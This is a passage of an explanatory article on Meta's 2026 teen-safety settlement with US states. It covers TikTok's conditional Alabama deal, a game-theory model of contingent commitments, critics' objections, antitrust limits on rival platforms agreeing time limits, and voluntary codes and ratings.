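TikTok settled with Alabama on September 25, days before a trial. The settlement terms listed in CNA's *TikTok reaches first state settlement over teen safety claims* (2026) include a two-hour daily limit for teenagers in the state, pauses after 15 minutes of use, and stricter age checks. Keller found that TikTok had copied some of Meta's wording but that its product commitments were "pretty weak" by comparison.

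TikTok also made part of its payment conditional, but on other states rather than other companies. It pays Alabama $116.2 million initially and another $183.8 million if 40 attorneys general settle within a set period, according to Novak Jones (2026), in *TikTok reaches first state settlement over teen safety claims*. The full $300 million would be about $58 for each person in Alabama, close to the roughly $60 per person that Meta would pay in total under the main agreement. TikTok could come close to a "comparable" payment if it offered every state a similar rate, though nobody knows whether it will.

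One state's deal doesn't meet Meta's condition, and weaker terms may never count as equivalent. Alabama also signed Meta's settlement, so if TikTok's terms are more favourable for comparable claims, Meta might even ask Alabama to relax Meta's terms. PBS News' *TikTok reaches $400 million settlement with Justice Department over children's privacy* (2026) reports that TikTok also agreed in August to pay $400 million over federal children's privacy claims, but that case concerned data, not limits on use. Neither YouTube nor Snap appears to have made a deal with the states like Meta's.

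### What a conditional promise adds to the game

Suppose platform A can bind itself to use the safer feed if B does, and to keep the engaging one otherwise. B then earns 10 if it adopts the safer feed and 9 if it doesn't, so it adopts it. The promise works because B can no longer earn 12 by taking users' time from a safer rival.

Meta's promise is only partly conditional, because its two-hour limit applies whatever its rivals do. Suppose A makes half the full change immediately, and this moves both companies' profits halfway. While B holds out, A earns 8 and B earns 10.5. If B joins, A completes the change and both earn 10. B earns slightly more by holding out, so it will join only if refusing carries some penalty.

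| Share of the change A makes at once | B holds out | B joins | Penalty needed before B joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 10 | None |
| Half | 10.5 | 10 | More than 0.5 |
| All | 12 | 10 | More than 2 |

In this example, the contingent terms reduce the penalty that regulators have to threaten from 2 to 0.5. Regulators still need to threaten a penalty unless A starts with less than a third of the change. States that want Meta to protect teenagers immediately therefore have to put more pressure on its rivals afterwards. B must also pay to join, and if its payment is worth 1, the threatened penalty has to exceed 1.5.

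The extra $5 billion gives the states a reason to apply that pressure. Minnesota, for example, gets at least $214 million and would get up to $93 million more if the other companies joined. Joseph McNally, a lawyer quoted by the Daily Journal, said Meta was strategically encouraging states to hold TikTok and YouTube to the same standards to avoid a business disadvantage.

Keller describes the arrangement as a corporation paying state officials a "bounty" to impose rules on its competitors, and knows of no precedent. The closest is the 1998 settlement between the states and the big cigarette makers, which reduces the makers' payments if they lose market share to companies that never signed. Gioino says that settlement worked in the opposite way from Meta's because it protected the signers from being undercut. But like Meta's, it gave states a financial reason to act on companies that hadn't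 signed, since states could avoid the reduction by passing and enforcing laws that made those companies put money aside.

The scheme can fail in several ways. All three rivals have to join, so if TikTok and YouTube accept and Snap refuses, Meta's limit stays at two hours. A state may also leave the suing to others, because a lawsuit in Ohio that brings in YouTube helps every state collect. The states earn the bounty for terms equivalent to Meta's, so an attorney general who made TikTok give up infinite scroll would get nothing extra from Meta.

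Teenagers could also move to platforms the condition doesn't cover, such as Discord, Roblox, or a new app that hasn't yet reached 5 million teenage users. That matters less if they spend some of the freed time sleeping, just as many people in the earlier phone experiments did something else when researchers blocked an app.

### An industry standard or a burden on rivals?

Meta says that teenagers who face restrictions on one app "simply move to another", so only a common standard will work. Evidence from outages and bans largely supports this, though Meta has an obvious interest in saying it. Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta employee turned critic, told Bansal and Hendrix that she agrees with the company on this point and that the settlement's terms could become something like a national baseline. Zweifel-Keegan argues in *A view from DC* that the deal speeds up protections that lawmakers have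 long wanted but couldn't impose.

Techdirt's *Meta Just Paid Nearly $17 Billion* (2026) claims in its full title that the company bought the chance to write every other platform's child safety rules. In *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice*, Swift and Dinzeo (2026) suggest more cautiously that the deal could push rivals into the same regime while leaving Meta's core recommendation business largely intact.

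Equal time limits can affect platforms unequally. In a 2023 Gallup survey, American teenagers reported an average of 1.9 hours a day on YouTube, 1.5 on TikTok and 0.9 on Instagram. A one-hour limit on each would take much more time from Meta's two main rivals than from Instagram. In TikTok's own tests, teenagers averaged about 108 minutes a day on the app. If none of them could exceed 60 minutes, that average would fall by at least 44%.

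But a limit may hit TikTok hardest because TikTok has the most excessive use. Meta's profiting from a rule isn't a reason to oppose it either, since a common rule can benefit companies and users alike. A better reason for suspicion is that the terms allow engagement-based feeds and infinite scroll to stay on by default. If the deal becomes the national standard, every platform can keep those defaults, and states may find it harder to ask for more.

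The process also has critics. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said in OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) that governments usually regulate an industry through legislation or an agency, with safeguards for constitutional rights. Lawfare published a sharper version of this objection, calling the settlement "jawboning", meaning that officials press a company to restrict speech that the First Amendment stops them from restricting directly. Teenagers who lose access to their apps at night had no say in the deal and may find it hard to challenge.

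Holdouts have an extra reason to wait if they think a court will accept that argument. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, thinks Meta might succeed in moving the industry towards strict age checks and controls on children's use. He doubts the deal will stop the many other lawsuits against Meta.

### What competitors may agree among themselves

Meta, TikTok and YouTube could face an antitrust challenge if they agreed on a one-hour limit among themselves, without involving the states. In the US, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds automatically, such as price fixing, and weigh the effects of most others on competition. A shared time limit would reduce the number of ads the companies can show to teenagers, which could raise ad prices, so advertisers might argue that it is an agreement to restrict output.

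Safety may not be a valid legal defense for such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The engineers had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that companies can't defend a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Platforms that agreed to stop competing for teenagers' time would want to make almost the same claim.

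Competitors have more freedom to cooperate when each company still sets its own feed. Large platforms already share digital fingerprints of known terrorist and child abuse material, which helps all of them find it and doesn't stop any of them from doing more. Common definitions of harm, or a shared method for measuring it, should also be fairly safe legally if no company has to use a particular ranking.

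Standards can also benefit the companies that write them. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1988, makers of steel electrical pipe had packed a fire safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic pipe out of its code. The Court refused to exempt the steel pipe makers from antitrust law. For example, a standard for feeds that required an expensive age-checking system could protect Meta from new competitors at least as much as it protected children.

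European law gives more weight to wider benefits. In 1999 the European Commission allowed washing machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models. But in 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. An agreement that sets a minimum level of safety is therefore easier to defend than one that stops companies from exceeding it.

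Meta's settlement reduces the antitrust risk because each company makes its promises to the states, not to a rival. American law also generally protects companies that ask the government for rules, even ones that would hurt their competitors. A court might not extend that protection to a contract that pays the government to seek such rules, so this part of the deal could still be open to challenge.

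### Ratings and codes

Voluntary codes have had some success where outsiders could check them. In 2016 Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Microsoft agreed with the European Commission to review most reports of illegal hate speech within a day. Outside groups tested whether the companies complied by sending in reports.

| | 2016 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports reviewed within a day | 40% | 90% | 64% |
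| Reported posts removed | 28% | 71% | 64% |

Published scores probably contributed to the early improvement, but the companies could let standards slip without paying a fine. They could also leave a code, as Twitter did with the EU's separate code on disinformation in 2023.

Advertisers have also tried to set standards together through the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, which drew up common definitions of harmful content so that they could avoid advertising beside it. In August 2024, X sued the alliance's parent organisation and several advertisers, alleging an illegal boycott. The alliance closed within days, citing limited resources. The lawsuit shows how antitrust law can discourage advertisers from acting together, even when each remains free to leave an unsafe platform on its own.

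Parents also can't tell which feed is safer, and a rating could help with that. Ratings can work if someone enforces them, as American video games show. When the FTC sent children into shops to try to buy games rated for ages 17 and over, 85% succeeded in 2000, but only 13% did in 2013.

In early 2026 Meta, TikTok and Snap agreed to let an outside programme rate how well they protect teenagers' mental health. Rating a feed is much harder than rating a game, because the company can change the feed every week and each teenager sees a different version. Like auditors, raters would need to measure what teenagers see and how late at night they watch, and most of that data is available only to the company.
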